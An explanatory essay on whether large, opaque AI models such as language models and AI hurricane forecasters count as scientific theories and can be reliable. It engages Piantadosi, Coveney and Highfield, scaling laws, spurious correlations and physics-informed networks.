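However, the recipe explains how a mechanism came about, but not what it is. A biologist can understand natural selection without knowing how a kidney works. Similarly, nobody who read the training code for Claude 3.5 Haiku would have guessed that it adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths.

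The recipe is also short only because it leaves out the data, which must be the source of most of a language model's knowledge. The training code, like the transformer's equations, is much the same for English and Chinese, so it can't explain how the two languages differ.

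## Must a good explanation of language or another complex subject be small?

A good explanation probably doesn't have to be small. Some subjects may have no short account, and a short theory can be wrong. But a large model isn't an explanation just because it predicts accurately, and linguists have argued since 2023 about whether language models offer anything more than predictions.

### Language models as theories of language

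Generative grammar, the tradition Noam Chomsky founded, looks for a small set of abstract principles behind all human languages. Many of its supporters think children are born with some of these principles. *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (Piantadosi, 2024) argues that language models succeed without such principles and are themselves theories of language.

One of his arguments uses gravity. A physicist who doesn't know whether gravity falls off as 1/r or 1/r² could write a formula that contains both:

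F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

If measurements give an α near 1, the first law is right, and if they give an α near 0, the second is. Fitting a parameter can therefore help choose between theories. Piantadosi then rewrites the formula so that it gives the same forces but nobody can easily see which α goes with which law. He thinks a language model is like this on a huge scale, in that training selects a theory from a vast number of possible ones, and the theory is in the weights even if people can't read it.

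Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, reply that the physicist already had both laws, and that fitting α only selected one. This is a good objection because an α of 0 gets its meaning from a law that somebody can state, and nobody has written down the candidate theories that a transformer's weights can express.

Piantadosi is more convincing against Chomsky's old argument that a child can't learn a billion parameters in a childhood of only 100 million seconds. A learner doesn't have to set parameters one at a time. A single sentence with the subject before the verb can shift millions of weights. Chomsky's argument would also rule out learning by the brain, which has about 80 billion neurons, each with thousands of connections.

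Part of the disagreement is about whether "language" means the sentences people produce or the mental ability that produces them. Another reply, Katzir's *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, is about the ability, as its title makes clear. A model could be an excellent theory of the sentences and a poor one of the ability. Kodner and colleagues compare this to two clocks that look the same from outside, although one is digital and the other has gears.

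### Was Ptolemy's theory too big?

Kodner and colleagues compared language models to Ptolemy's epicycles three years before Coveney and Highfield did. Ptolemy's system at first fitted the observations better than Copernicus's, which put the Sun at the centre, but Copernicus was closer to the truth. They argue that linguistic theory can likewise explain language even if it predicts text less well than a language model.

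Their example is the difference between "she walks" and "she walk". In one generative theory, the verb copies person and number from its subject, which it finds through the structure of the sentence, not by counting words. The theory therefore predicts that no language, including those nobody has studied yet, makes its verbs agree with whichever noun comes third. A model trained on English text doesn't provide a prediction like this.

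The comparison with Ptolemy is less helpful for judging size. Ptolemy's system had far fewer parameters than any modern language model, and Copernicus used epicycles too. A bigger problem than the number of epicycles is that enough of them can trace almost any path, so a good fit is little evidence of what moves the planets.

What ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement was a new kind of observation. In his system Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full. In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that it sometimes does. (This didn't prove Copernicus right, because Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, gives the same phases.)

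Someone could also use the comparison to excuse any theory that predicts badly. Piantadosi complains that generative linguists have not tested their theories on SyntaxGym, a standard set of grammar tests on which a version of GPT-2 scored nearly 90%. But high scores on such tests can be misleading. Kodner and colleagues inspected the subject-verb agreement sentences in a similar set, BLiMP, and found that the verb comes right after its subject in two-thirds of them. In the rest, the verb always agrees with the first noun, so a model could get full marks just by matching the verb to the first noun.

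Their best argument concerns three bodies that attract one another. No practical formula gives the bodies' positions far into the future, and neural networks have become good at predicting them, but nobody wants to replace Newton's law with such a network. Language has no agreed counterpart to Newton's law, though, and Piantadosi disputes that generative grammar could be one. The example does show that a one-line law can have consequences too complicated for any short formula, so a short theory of language might be true even if only huge models can predict text.

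### How long is a theory?

Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, thinks linguists too often talk about "genuine explanation" without saying how to measure it. Chesi proposes measuring how much space a theory takes up and how efficiently a learner that uses it can acquire a language from realistic data.

To illustrate the first measure, Chesi takes two tiny grammars from Chomsky:

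Grammar 1: X → Y W B, X → Y W

Grammar 2: X → B W Y, X → Y W

Let Y be "read", W "the book" and B "in the library". Both grammars allow "read the book". The first also allows "read the book in the library", and the second "in the library the book read". They have the same number of rules and symbols, but Chomsky says that only the first is a genuine explanation, because it captures that B is optional. Chesi points out that the first grammar's two rules can also be shortened to one, X → Y W (B), while the second's can't. In this case, at least, the grammar that Chomsky intuitively prefers is also the shorter one after compression.

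A fuller version of this measure, called minimum description length, adds the bits needed to write down the theory to the bits needed to encode the data using the theory. Graf, another linguist in the debate, objects that with enough data, the length of the theory becomes negligible. The size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro supports his objection, since its weights take up 6.4 trillion bits, or only 0.2 bits per training token. If a one-page grammar needed just 0.2 bits more than the model to encode each token, it would score worse than the model on this measure.

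The result is the opposite for the amount of language a child hears, which *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) puts at under 100 million words by about age 13. Listing those words one by one would take roughly 2 billion bits, so DeepSeek's model is about 3,000 times longer than the text it would be summarizing. Whether a trillion-parameter model counts as a compact theory therefore depends on how much text it has to account for.

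Chesi responds to Graf that researchers should choose data more carefully instead of collecting more. A few pairs of sentences on which two theories disagree are more useful than another trillion tokens, much as astronomers learned more from seeing the phases of Venus than they would have from another century of recorded positions.

Chesi also warns critics not to confuse a trained model with its architecture. Generative linguists distinguish an adult's grammar from the inborn ability that let a child acquire it, and the architecture is the better counterpart to that ability. An architecture takes up very little space, but a transformer that needs thousands of times more text than a child would do badly on Chesi's second measure, learning efficiency.

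### The case for large theories

Physics may have given people the wrong idea of what a theory looks like. In *Billion-Parameter Theories* (Conffab, 2026), Sean Linehan argues that short laws such as F = ma worked for complicated systems but not for truly complex ones, such as economies. Complexity science found short principles, but these describe the general shape of events and are too vague to guide action. A language model is tiny compared with all human language use, and people can use it to make predictions and ask what would happen if something were different. Linehan concludes that it is a theory of language use "in every sense that matters". He thinks the weights will always be vast and specific to one subject, but the architecture that learns them might be compact and universal.

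Mathematics gives some support to the view that a good explanation need not be small. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n binary digits have a binary description more than ten digits shorter, because there are too few short descriptions. Text is much more regular than a typical string, but parts of language are arbitrary. Any complete account of English has to list facts that nobody could derive from a general principle, such as that "dog" means a dog or that the past tense of "go" is "went".

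Piantadosi makes a similar argument about the stock market. The immediate cause of a share price may be that somebody bid $142, but the causes further back soon become too numerous to follow. Language might be like that too, and he sees no reason for science to exclude what people can't grasp intuitively. But the text that a model learns from contains much more than language. Piantadosi cites evidence that models learn most of grammar and word meaning from 10 to 100 million words, and that the rest of training goes mainly into other skills, such as knowledge of the world. Kodner and colleagues doubt this evidence because it relies on BLiMP. If the evidence is right, the theory of grammar inside a trillion-parameter model may be much smaller than the model.

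The neuroscientist Uri Hasson and two colleagues applied the idea to the brain in 2020. They argued that brains and artificial networks both work by "direct fit". Each uses a huge number of parameters to fit a dense sample of the world, then handles new cases by interpolating between familiar ones. Evolution works in a similar way, since it produced eyes without any theory of optics. If Hasson and his colleagues are right, the few simple rules that some neuroscientists look for inside the brain may not exist. Direct fit is a good description of the transformer that predicted planetary orbits but not forces. But it is reliable only where there are plenty of examples, so it doesn't describe well how engineers planned the first flight to the Moon.

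A more pessimistic argument is that people may run out of short explanations even if good explanations exist. In *The End of Insight*, Horgan traces this idea to a 2006 essay by the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who noticed that proofs increasingly relied on enormous computer calculations. Mathematicians could tell that a theorem was true but not why, and Strogatz expected the same to happen in physics and then biology. In 2018, after the program AlphaZero taught itself to play brilliant chess, he hoped that machines might explain their reasoning and start a new age of insight. But he thought they would eventually leave people behind as "spectators". *Perceiving Wholes* (2006) quotes the end of the 2006 essay, where Strogatz warns of a new authoritarianism that comes from science itself, presumably because people would have to take its results on trust.

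Strogatz and Linehan could both be right, but they disagree with Coveney and Highfield in different ways. Linehan thinks a large model already is the theory. Strogatz worries that a machine could have an explanation no person can follow, which doesn't imply that today's language models have one.

### Many mechanisms for the same data

The main argument against treating an accurate model as a theory is that very different mechanisms can produce the same data. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that had round yellow peas with plants that had wrinkled green ones, and the offspring all had round yellow peas. When he crossed these hybrids with each other, about 9 of every 16 peas in the next generation were round and yellow, 3 were round and green, 3 were wrinkled and yellow, and 1 was wrinkled and green.

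In Mendel's explanation, a plant has two factors for each trait and passes on one of them at random. A single factor for round or yellow is enough to make a pea round or yellow, so three-quarters of the peas are round and, independently, three-quarters are yellow. McCormick invents a rival theory without inheritance, in which two weighted coin tosses determine each pea's traits. One coin lands "round" three-quarters of the time, and the other lands "yellow" equally often. This theory also predicts the 9:3:3:1 ratio, and counting a billion more peas from the same cross would not distinguish the two theories.

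A different cross would distinguish Mendel's theory from the coins. If a hybrid is crossed with a wrinkled green plant, the theory predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, so a quarter of the offspring should be wrinkled and green, whereas the coins would still give one in sixteen.

McCormick also trained small neural networks to predict offspring from the appearance of the parents. Sixty of them saw only crosses between hybrids and then had to predict the cross with a wrinkled green plant. Even among those with nearly the best test scores, the four predicted probabilities differed from the group's average by a total of 0.095, which shows that networks with similar scores can disagree about a new experiment. The figure fell to 0.029 when the training data included other labelled crosses, as expected, since these included the cross being predicted.

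In this example, the coins are simpler than Mendel's factors and fit the first data equally well, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the shorter theory is the better explanation. McCormick replies that choosing the simplest mechanism is an assumption, though often a useful one, and that researchers who rely on it should say how they measure simplicity and what evidence would prove them wrong.

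The same thing happened in nineteenth-century medicine, when many people thought that bad air caused epidemics. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up sewage did improve health. But both facts also fit the theory that germs were to blame, and more records of smells and deaths would not have settled the matter. Comparisons of households with different water supplies and experiments with cultured microbes helped settle it.

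Different circuits can account for the same behaviour of a language model, and different mental mechanisms could account for the same text. Even if we identified the right circuit, we would still not know which mental mechanism produced the text.

### Evidence for the link

The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that how much we can learn from a neural network depends less on how opaque it is than on whether independent evidence links it to the thing it models. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty". Making the model simpler or more transparent would not remove this uncertainty.

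Sullivan discusses networks that recognise skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so such a network could help them learn which features matter. But Kodner and colleagues report that some of these networks relied on rulers and surgical ink marks in the pictures, which the accuracy scores had not revealed. People could recognise this as a mistake because they knew that rulers don't cause cancer.

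Opacity can still make the link between a model and its target harder to check. Leivada, Dentella and Murphy (2023), in *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models*, point out that knowledge about a model must be translated into knowledge about its target, and argue that this requires transparency. That seems too strict as a general rule, because experiments on people can test an opaque model's predictions. But it is hard to compare a mechanism in the model with one in the brain when neither is known.

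Suzuki and Sugawara discuss how to show that a language model works like the human language ability. The model would have to receive input similar to what people receive, predict a wide range of human behaviour, and have internal activity that corresponds to the brain's. Some object-recognition networks come close. Their early, middle and late layers match successive stages of the visual system, and they make mistakes similar to those of people and monkeys.

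The evidence for language is weaker. Models underestimate how much misleading sentence structure slows readers down. One study found that transformers could predict much of the brain's response to sentences, but a later analysis of some of the same data attributed much of this success to simple features such as sentence length and word position. Researchers also know less about the stages of language processing in the brain than about those of vision, so they have no clear standard for a good match.

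### Is brevity part of an explanation?

Suppose someone with an unlimited memory knew every part of a trillion-part mechanism, knew how the parts worked together, and could work out what would happen if any of them changed. This person would have an explanation by the usual definition of a mechanism, which has no limit on length. The rest of us would not understand it because of our own limits. This suggests that an explanation needs to be short only so that humans can understand it.

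The Transmitter gives two reasons why brevity still matters. People can hold a compressed theory in their heads and work out its consequences in their imagination, and the theory can apply to new areas. For instance, the idea that brain cells detect simple visual features, such as lines at a certain angle, later inspired a design for image-recognition networks. Only the first reason depends on the limits of human memory. Even a person with unlimited memory would want to know that the same law governs an apple and the Moon. But that law would cover the same cases whether someone stated it in one line or a thousand pages.

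Brevity can also be a reason to believe a theory, because a formula with few adjustable numbers is less likely to fit by luck. But scientists can test a large model on new data instead. Dubova (2025) treats simplicity as a proxy for the traits scientists want in a model, and points to successful complex models, such as those for protein folding and climate forecasting.

Many good explanations are long but made of short pieces. Nobody can hold all of human physiology in their head, but a doctor can understand the heart and the kidneys separately and then how each affects the other. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) proposes that AI for scientific discovery should likewise build complicated explanations from a small library of reusable mechanisms. In other complex systems, a few effective variables can stand in for all the parts. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer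 and Mitchell, 2025) treats this as a sign of emergence.

So a language model's size matters less than whether its contents can be divided up or summarized in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses one addition feature in several contexts, which is encouraging, but this is a single example in a model that researchers mostly don't understand.

### What large models can teach people about language

A language model can show that something is possible even if it works nothing like a person. Suzuki and Sugawara compare this to the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of counter sit on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Even when the threshold is only a third, the grid becomes segregated. This refutes the idea that segregation requires strong prejudice, though it doesn't explain why any real city is segregated.

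Language models might refute similar claims about what children need in order to learn grammar. To turn "The accordion that is being repaired is out in the rain" into a question, a speaker must move the second "is" to the front, not the first. Generative linguists have long argued that children hear too little evidence to learn such rules without inborn knowledge of sentence structure. ChatGPT formed this question correctly in early 2023, although nobody had built a rule about sentence structure into it.

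However, ChatGPT was trained on vastly more words than any child encounters. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, is a fairer test. Some of its models matched much larger ones on measures of grammar and understanding, but many of the best were trained on the same text hundreds or thousands of times. Suzuki and Sugawara cite mixed results on difficult constructions. In one study, many models did poorly on them and often learned patterns found in no known language more readily than natural ones. In another, models' judgments mostly reflected sentence structure.

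Transformers aren't blank slates either. Kodner and colleagues describe an experiment in which several kinds of network learned from examples that fitted both a rule based on structure and a rule based on word order. Transformers adopted the structural rule, while some other kinds adopted the word-order rule. A transformer's success therefore shows at most that a learner doesn't need explicit rules of grammar, not that it can do without any helpful bias. A generative linguist could say that this bias is part of what they meant by inborn knowledge.

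Researchers can also change a model to test an idea about language, which they can't do with a child. Chesi's team built a small network with a component meant to imitate Merge, the operation that combines two words or phrases into a larger one in Chomsky's recent theories. The network's overall score on BLiMP barely reached the baseline. But within groups of sentence pairs testing the same rule, the network made the same choice more than 80% of the time, whether that was the grammatical sentence or the ungrammatical one. Chesi sees this as a sign of linguistic consistency. This consistency is weak evidence for Merge, since a network that always preferred the shorter sentence could be just as consistent.

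*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) takes the middle position that the models give linguists important insights but don't make their theories of structure obsolete. One possible insight concerns the accordion question, which many generative theories derive from the statement by moving "is". Piantadosi thinks it very unlikely that language models do this, and if he is right, people may not do it either. Linguists could look for differences between the two accounts, for example in the mistakes they predict children will make.

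Language models can suggest such hypotheses in conversation too, but McCormick warns that they tend to reduce many possible explanations to one fluent story. He recommends that anyone who proposes a mechanism also list the rival explanations that still fit the data and name at least one observation that would rule the proposal out.

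## Does missing mechanistic insight make predictions unreliable, and does adding physics help?

Missing mechanistic insight does not by itself make predictions unreliable. Nobody can interpret the weights of Google DeepMind's hurricane model, yet for two seasons it has predicted storm tracks better than the US National Hurricane Center at most lead times. Adding physics has improved some models, but it requires equations people already know, and it doesn't make a network's weights interpretable.

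### From meaningless weights to bad predictions

A model with a vast number of free weights can fit almost any relationship, including accidental ones. Coveney and Highfield think this is why such models are unreliable on unseen data. They add that the weights are meaningless, so nobody can tell which ones to adjust to make the predictions less uncertain. In their view, more data and larger models won't solve the problem.

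If a simulation of flow through a pipe is uncertain mainly because the fluid's viscosity is uncertain, an engineer can measure the viscosity more carefully. No experiment measures an individual weight in a neural network. But people can estimate a network's uncertainty even if they don't know how to reduce it. Edeling and Coveney did this without knowing what any weight meant.

A model that can fit accidental patterns in its training data won't necessarily fail on new data. A tide table is reliable even though it doesn't explain the tides. Conversely, meteorologists know the equations of the atmosphere well but can't predict the weather on a particular day two months from now, because small errors grow too fast. People have to test an opaque model to find out whether it is reliable.

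### The wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, base their case against larger models on scaling laws. They write a model's average penalty, or loss, as A/N^α, where N is the amount of data, parameters or computing. They cite published exponents between 0.05 and 0.095 but generously use 0.1. Cutting the loss tenfold then takes 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, times the resources. Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, has an exponent of 1/2, so cutting its error tenfold takes only 100 times as many samples.

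Coveney and Succi formally define a wall as a point where more resources make the results worse, and they acknowledge that language models have not reached one. In a follow-up, *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) again accept this but call the trend unsustainable because halving the loss takes 1,024 times the resources.

Text is partly unpredictable, because a writer could often have chosen another word, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A perfect model of fair coin tosses has a loss of about 0.69, and nobody would call it unreliable for that. These figures instead treat the loss as an error that should fall to zero. In Hoffmann's scaling law, the loss can't fall below 1.69, and a model with 70 billion parameters is already at 1.94. Halving the remaining 0.25 would take about 8 times as many parameters and 12 times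 as much data, or roughly 90 times as much computing. That is a large increase, but far smaller than the millionfold increase that an exponent of 0.05 for computing would imply.

Succi and colleagues reply that a floor makes matters worse, because the total loss then falls even more slowly in percentage terms. Their arithmetic is right, but a loss near its floor falls slowly because little avoidable error is left, which is hardly a sign of unreliability.

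They also attribute the small exponents to how complicated the data are, not to meaningless weights. Suppose the data vary in d independent ways, and someone divides this d-dimensional space into small cubes and fits a linear formula in each. Halving the cubes' sides cuts the squared error by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many cubes, so the exponent is 4/d. For language models they put d at about 100, which gives 0.04. Conventional grid methods, whose numbers all have a physical meaning, would do worse. By Coveney and Succi's own calculation, a typical one has an exponent below 0.1 in any problem with more than 20 dimensions.

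Coveney and Succi also call the loss a "pseudo-metric", because a lower loss doesn't always mean better answers. The warning is fair, but it weakens their own argument, since a slowly falling loss is then weak evidence of how fast reliability improves. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) suggests that an apparent wall may be specific to one task, one resource and one range of budgets. The wall would prove temporary if longer training restored the earlier rate of progress, but a real limit would be more likely if several well-chosen designs all levelled off at the same loss.

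### Spurious correlations

Coveney and Highfield also argue that accidental correlations outnumber real ones as datasets grow, so more data can make a language model worse. They rely on Calude and Longo's *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (2016), which proved that every large enough dataset, even a random one, contains regular patterns.

One of Calude and Longo's examples is the string 01100110, in which no three equal digits are equally spaced. If the next digit is 0, there are zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9. If it is 1, there are ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. Every string of nine binary digits contains three equal digits that are equally spaced. Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in randomly generated data. Since nearly all long strings have no shorter description and so count as random, they conclude that most correlations are spurious.

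The theorems are about patterns found by looking back through the data. They don't show that a model trained to predict will rely on such patterns. A person who noticed zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9 of a random string and bet on another at position 13 would win half the time, and a test on new data would expose the mistake.

More data can add accidental correlations or weaken them, depending on how the dataset grows. Researchers who record 1,000 unrelated quantities can compare 499,500 pairs, and about 25,000 of these will look related at the usual 5% threshold. Recording more quantities adds more such pairs. Recording each quantity more often makes the accidental correlations weaker, because two unrelated series of n values typically have a correlation of about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a hundred values and 0.001 for a million. Training on more text is mostly like recording the same quantities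 more often, since the vocabulary stays the same. So the theorems don't support the claim that more text makes a model worse.

A more dangerous kind of correlation holds in the available data but disappears when circumstances change, like the one between rulers and skin cancer in photographs. Testing the model on more photographs from the same clinics would not reveal the problem. Someone who knows how cancer develops would see it at once, so here a lack of insight does make a model less reliable. Calude and Longo's definition excludes such cases, though they mention that other kinds of spurious correlation exist. They also argued against a narrower claim than Coveney and Highfield did, namely that finding correlations could replace the scientific method.

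### Hurricanes

Weather forecasting is a good test of reliability on unseen data because forecasters publish their predictions before anyone knows the outcome. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a network trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 tropical cyclones. For storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of track, strength and wind extent were on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

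The results from the 2026 season are similar. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that, up to September 6, the model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts at five days, and its predictions of storm strength were about as good. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026).

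However, the model's predicted tracks can swing back and forth, as they did for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September. The model had the smallest track errors overall for that storm, but James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. This matters to people deciding whether to evacuate. Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that specialists still have to judge which models best capture a given storm.

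DeepMind's model also gives an estimate of uncertainty, which Coveney and Highfield say current AI lacks. It can generate 1,000 scenarios for each storm. If hurricane-force winds reach a town in 300 of them, the forecast probability is 30%. Forecasters can check such figures without reading the model's weights, by collecting many 30% forecasts and counting how often the winds arrived.

The model predicts storms accurately but has done much less to explain them. It uses data on a 28-kilometre grid, about 100 times coarser than specialists thought necessary for predicting a storm's strength, which depends on small-scale processes around its core. Google DeepMind says that explaining this success "remains an open research question". The success suggests that coarse data contain more information about a storm's future strength than experts had assumed, but it does not yet reveal the mechanism.

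Physics contributed to these forecasts because, as Brown points out, the AI models were trained on a baseline produced by physics-based models. Weather services reconstruct the past atmosphere by combining observations with a physics-based model that fills the gaps, and the networks learn from the result. Coveney and Highfield can fairly say that this AI needed physics, but the physics was in its training data, and its weights did not have to be interpretable.

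### Storms without precedent

Coveney and Highfield say that AI can't predict weather so rare that the training data contain nothing like it, and cite *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025). Sun and colleagues removed all category 3 to 5 hurricanes from the training data of the AI weather model FourCastNet. The retrained model predicted ordinary weather as well as before but could not accurately predict category 5 storms. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean region, the model kept some ability to predict them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

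Hurricane Melissa in October 2025 seems to fit this pattern. It was the strongest storm ever to hit Jamaica, according to Michigan Public's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), and Google DeepMind says its model predicted both the rapid strengthening and the landfall. But other places had already had category 5 storms, so Melissa doesn't show that the model could predict a storm stronger than any on record. A physics-based model should have an advantage in predicting such a storm, because most of its equations don't come from past storms.

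AI models can fail on strong storms for reasons other than missing physics. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. In the 2025 season, the AI model of the European weather centre ECMWF predicted strength less accurately than a simple average of past storms would have.

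The training method is probably part of the reason. If a storm could be in either of two places, the forecast with the smallest average squared error shows a half-strength storm in each. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* compares versions of a model, including one that was not trained on forecasts several steps long. That version had a much smaller bias and predicted strength better than ECMWF's conventional model beyond 36 hours. The correction that Maier-Gerber and colleagues describe is also a learned model, and Local 10 reports that it reduced the error in strength by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. Both changes improved the forecasts without adding physics or making the models' weights interpretable.

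### A proof that a computer can check

In July 2025, Coveney and Succi wrote that GPT-4.5, a very large model, had brought no substantial gains in mathematics and science. In October 2026, an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science, as Fortnow (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of letters satisfies every condition in a list, such as "A or B or not C". With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices, so 30 letters give about a billion and 60 give about a billion billion. Under the hypothesis, any method must take time that grows exponentially with n. The system found a method whose time does not grow exponentially, and the program Lean checked every step of the proof.

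The model can't have copied this answer from its training data, because nobody knew it before. People can trust the answer without understanding the model, since Lean would have rejected a faulty proof no matter what produced it. Coveney and Succi had suggested using language models this way, to propose ideas that other software evaluates. The proof is weak evidence about whether size alone improves a model, because later training and extra computation while answering may matter as much.

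It also gave people insight into the subject. Within days, researchers had posted simpler proofs, which they could hardly have done without understanding the idea. They learned the idea from the model's output, and its weights remained as hard to interpret as before.

### How often models guess

Most questions have no proof for a program to check, so a model is more useful if it declines to answer when it would probably be wrong. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives models factual questions and, among those a model doesn't answer correctly, measures the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

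The share of a model's failures that are wrong answers rather than refusals makes a big difference to someone who has to rely on the answers. Suppose two models each fail to answer 40 questions out of 100 correctly. A model with a 59% rate gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 times, while a model with a 4% rate gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest.

Coveney and Highfield are right that some leading models handle uncertainty badly. But all four models have billions of unreadable weights, so opacity can't explain why one guesses nearly fifteen times as often as another. Differences in training are a more likely reason. A low guessing rate doesn't by itself make a model reliable, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. An answer of "I don't know" is also less precise than an error range on a measurement.

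### Big AI

Coveney and Highfield's remedy, "Big AI", combines machine learning with known physics. Ideally, the model's design would include conservation laws and symmetries, known equations would provide part of the calculation, and every prediction would have an error range. Each parameter would also correspond to a physical quantity or process.

There are two main ways to build a physical law into a neural network. A physics-informed neural network is trained with a penalty for violating the law, which makes violations small but still possible. The other way is to write the program so that violations can't happen. Suppose a network predicts how 20 litres of water will divide among three tanks, and its outputs are 2, 3 and 5. Doubling them gives 4, 6 and 10, which add up to 20. Rescaling like this conserves water for any positive outputs, so even a network with random weights would conserve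 water perfectly while getting the amount in every tank wrong.

Building physics into models has brought measurable gains, as in Christou and colleagues' experiments with planetary orbits. But one of their additions improved the predicted positions while making angular momentum, which should stay constant, drift more. Tucny and colleagues' failure on the harder fluid problem also shows that knowing the equation isn't always enough.

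The results for hurricanes are mixed. According to the American Institute of Physics, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest using a network that needs little computing power for a first estimate of the track, then a physics-based model combined with deep learning for more reliable estimates of strength. Up to early September 2026, the best forecasts of strength came from HCCA, which blends several models and corrects their biases as the season goes on. It has long relied mainly on physics-based models. This supports combining methods, but HCCA combines finished forecasts rather than building physical equations into a network. DeepMind's model, which has no such equations built in, also predicted strength better than the detailed physics-based hurricane models.

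### Obeying a law is different from having readable weights

Coveney and Highfield's table describes mechanistic insight in physics-informed AI as "Embedded", but that insight is only what people put in. The Burgers network's output closely satisfied its equation, yet its roughly 71,000 weights still looked almost random. A researcher who didn't know the equation could not have learned it from the weights.

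A model can also have readable parameters and still break a physical law. Suppose a model of a bouncing ball has each bounce reach 1.1 times the height of the last. The 1.1 is easy to interpret, but the ball would gain energy from nowhere. A project that aims for both built-in constraints and readable parameters therefore has to demonstrate each separately.

Some models combine physically meaningful parameters with ordinary network weights. For example, engineers can leave the viscosity in a fluid equation unknown and fit it together with the network's weights. The fitted viscosity is new information about the fluid, but the tens of thousands of weights still have no physical meaning. Giving every weight a physical meaning would be much harder, because the Burgers equation has only one constant and the network has 71,000 weights. A model with only meaningful parameters would probably have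 to be far smaller, and it would lose much of the flexibility that makes a network useful.

### Language has no equation to build in

Coveney and Highfield admit that physics-informed models need well-understood equations and may struggle in economics and social systems. Language poses the same problem. Software can check a predicted velocity against the Burgers equation, but there is no equation for checking a predicted next word after "The committee postponed its".

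A program could enforce some rules of grammar, for example by penalizing "she walk". But linguists disagree about the underlying rules, speakers often break them, and a grammatical sentence can be false. There is also no obvious set of quantities, comparable to mass or viscosity, that a language model's weights should represent.

Physics can still help check some of what a language model writes. For example, a program can use Newton's law to test a model's claim about when a planet will return to a certain position. But someone first has to turn the claim into a calculation, and the check comes after the model has answered, as it does with Lean. Coveney and Highfield acknowledge that explanations are harder to assess outside coding and mathematics. A lawyer can't use an equation to judge whether a summary of a witness's statement is fair, and has to compare it with the statement.
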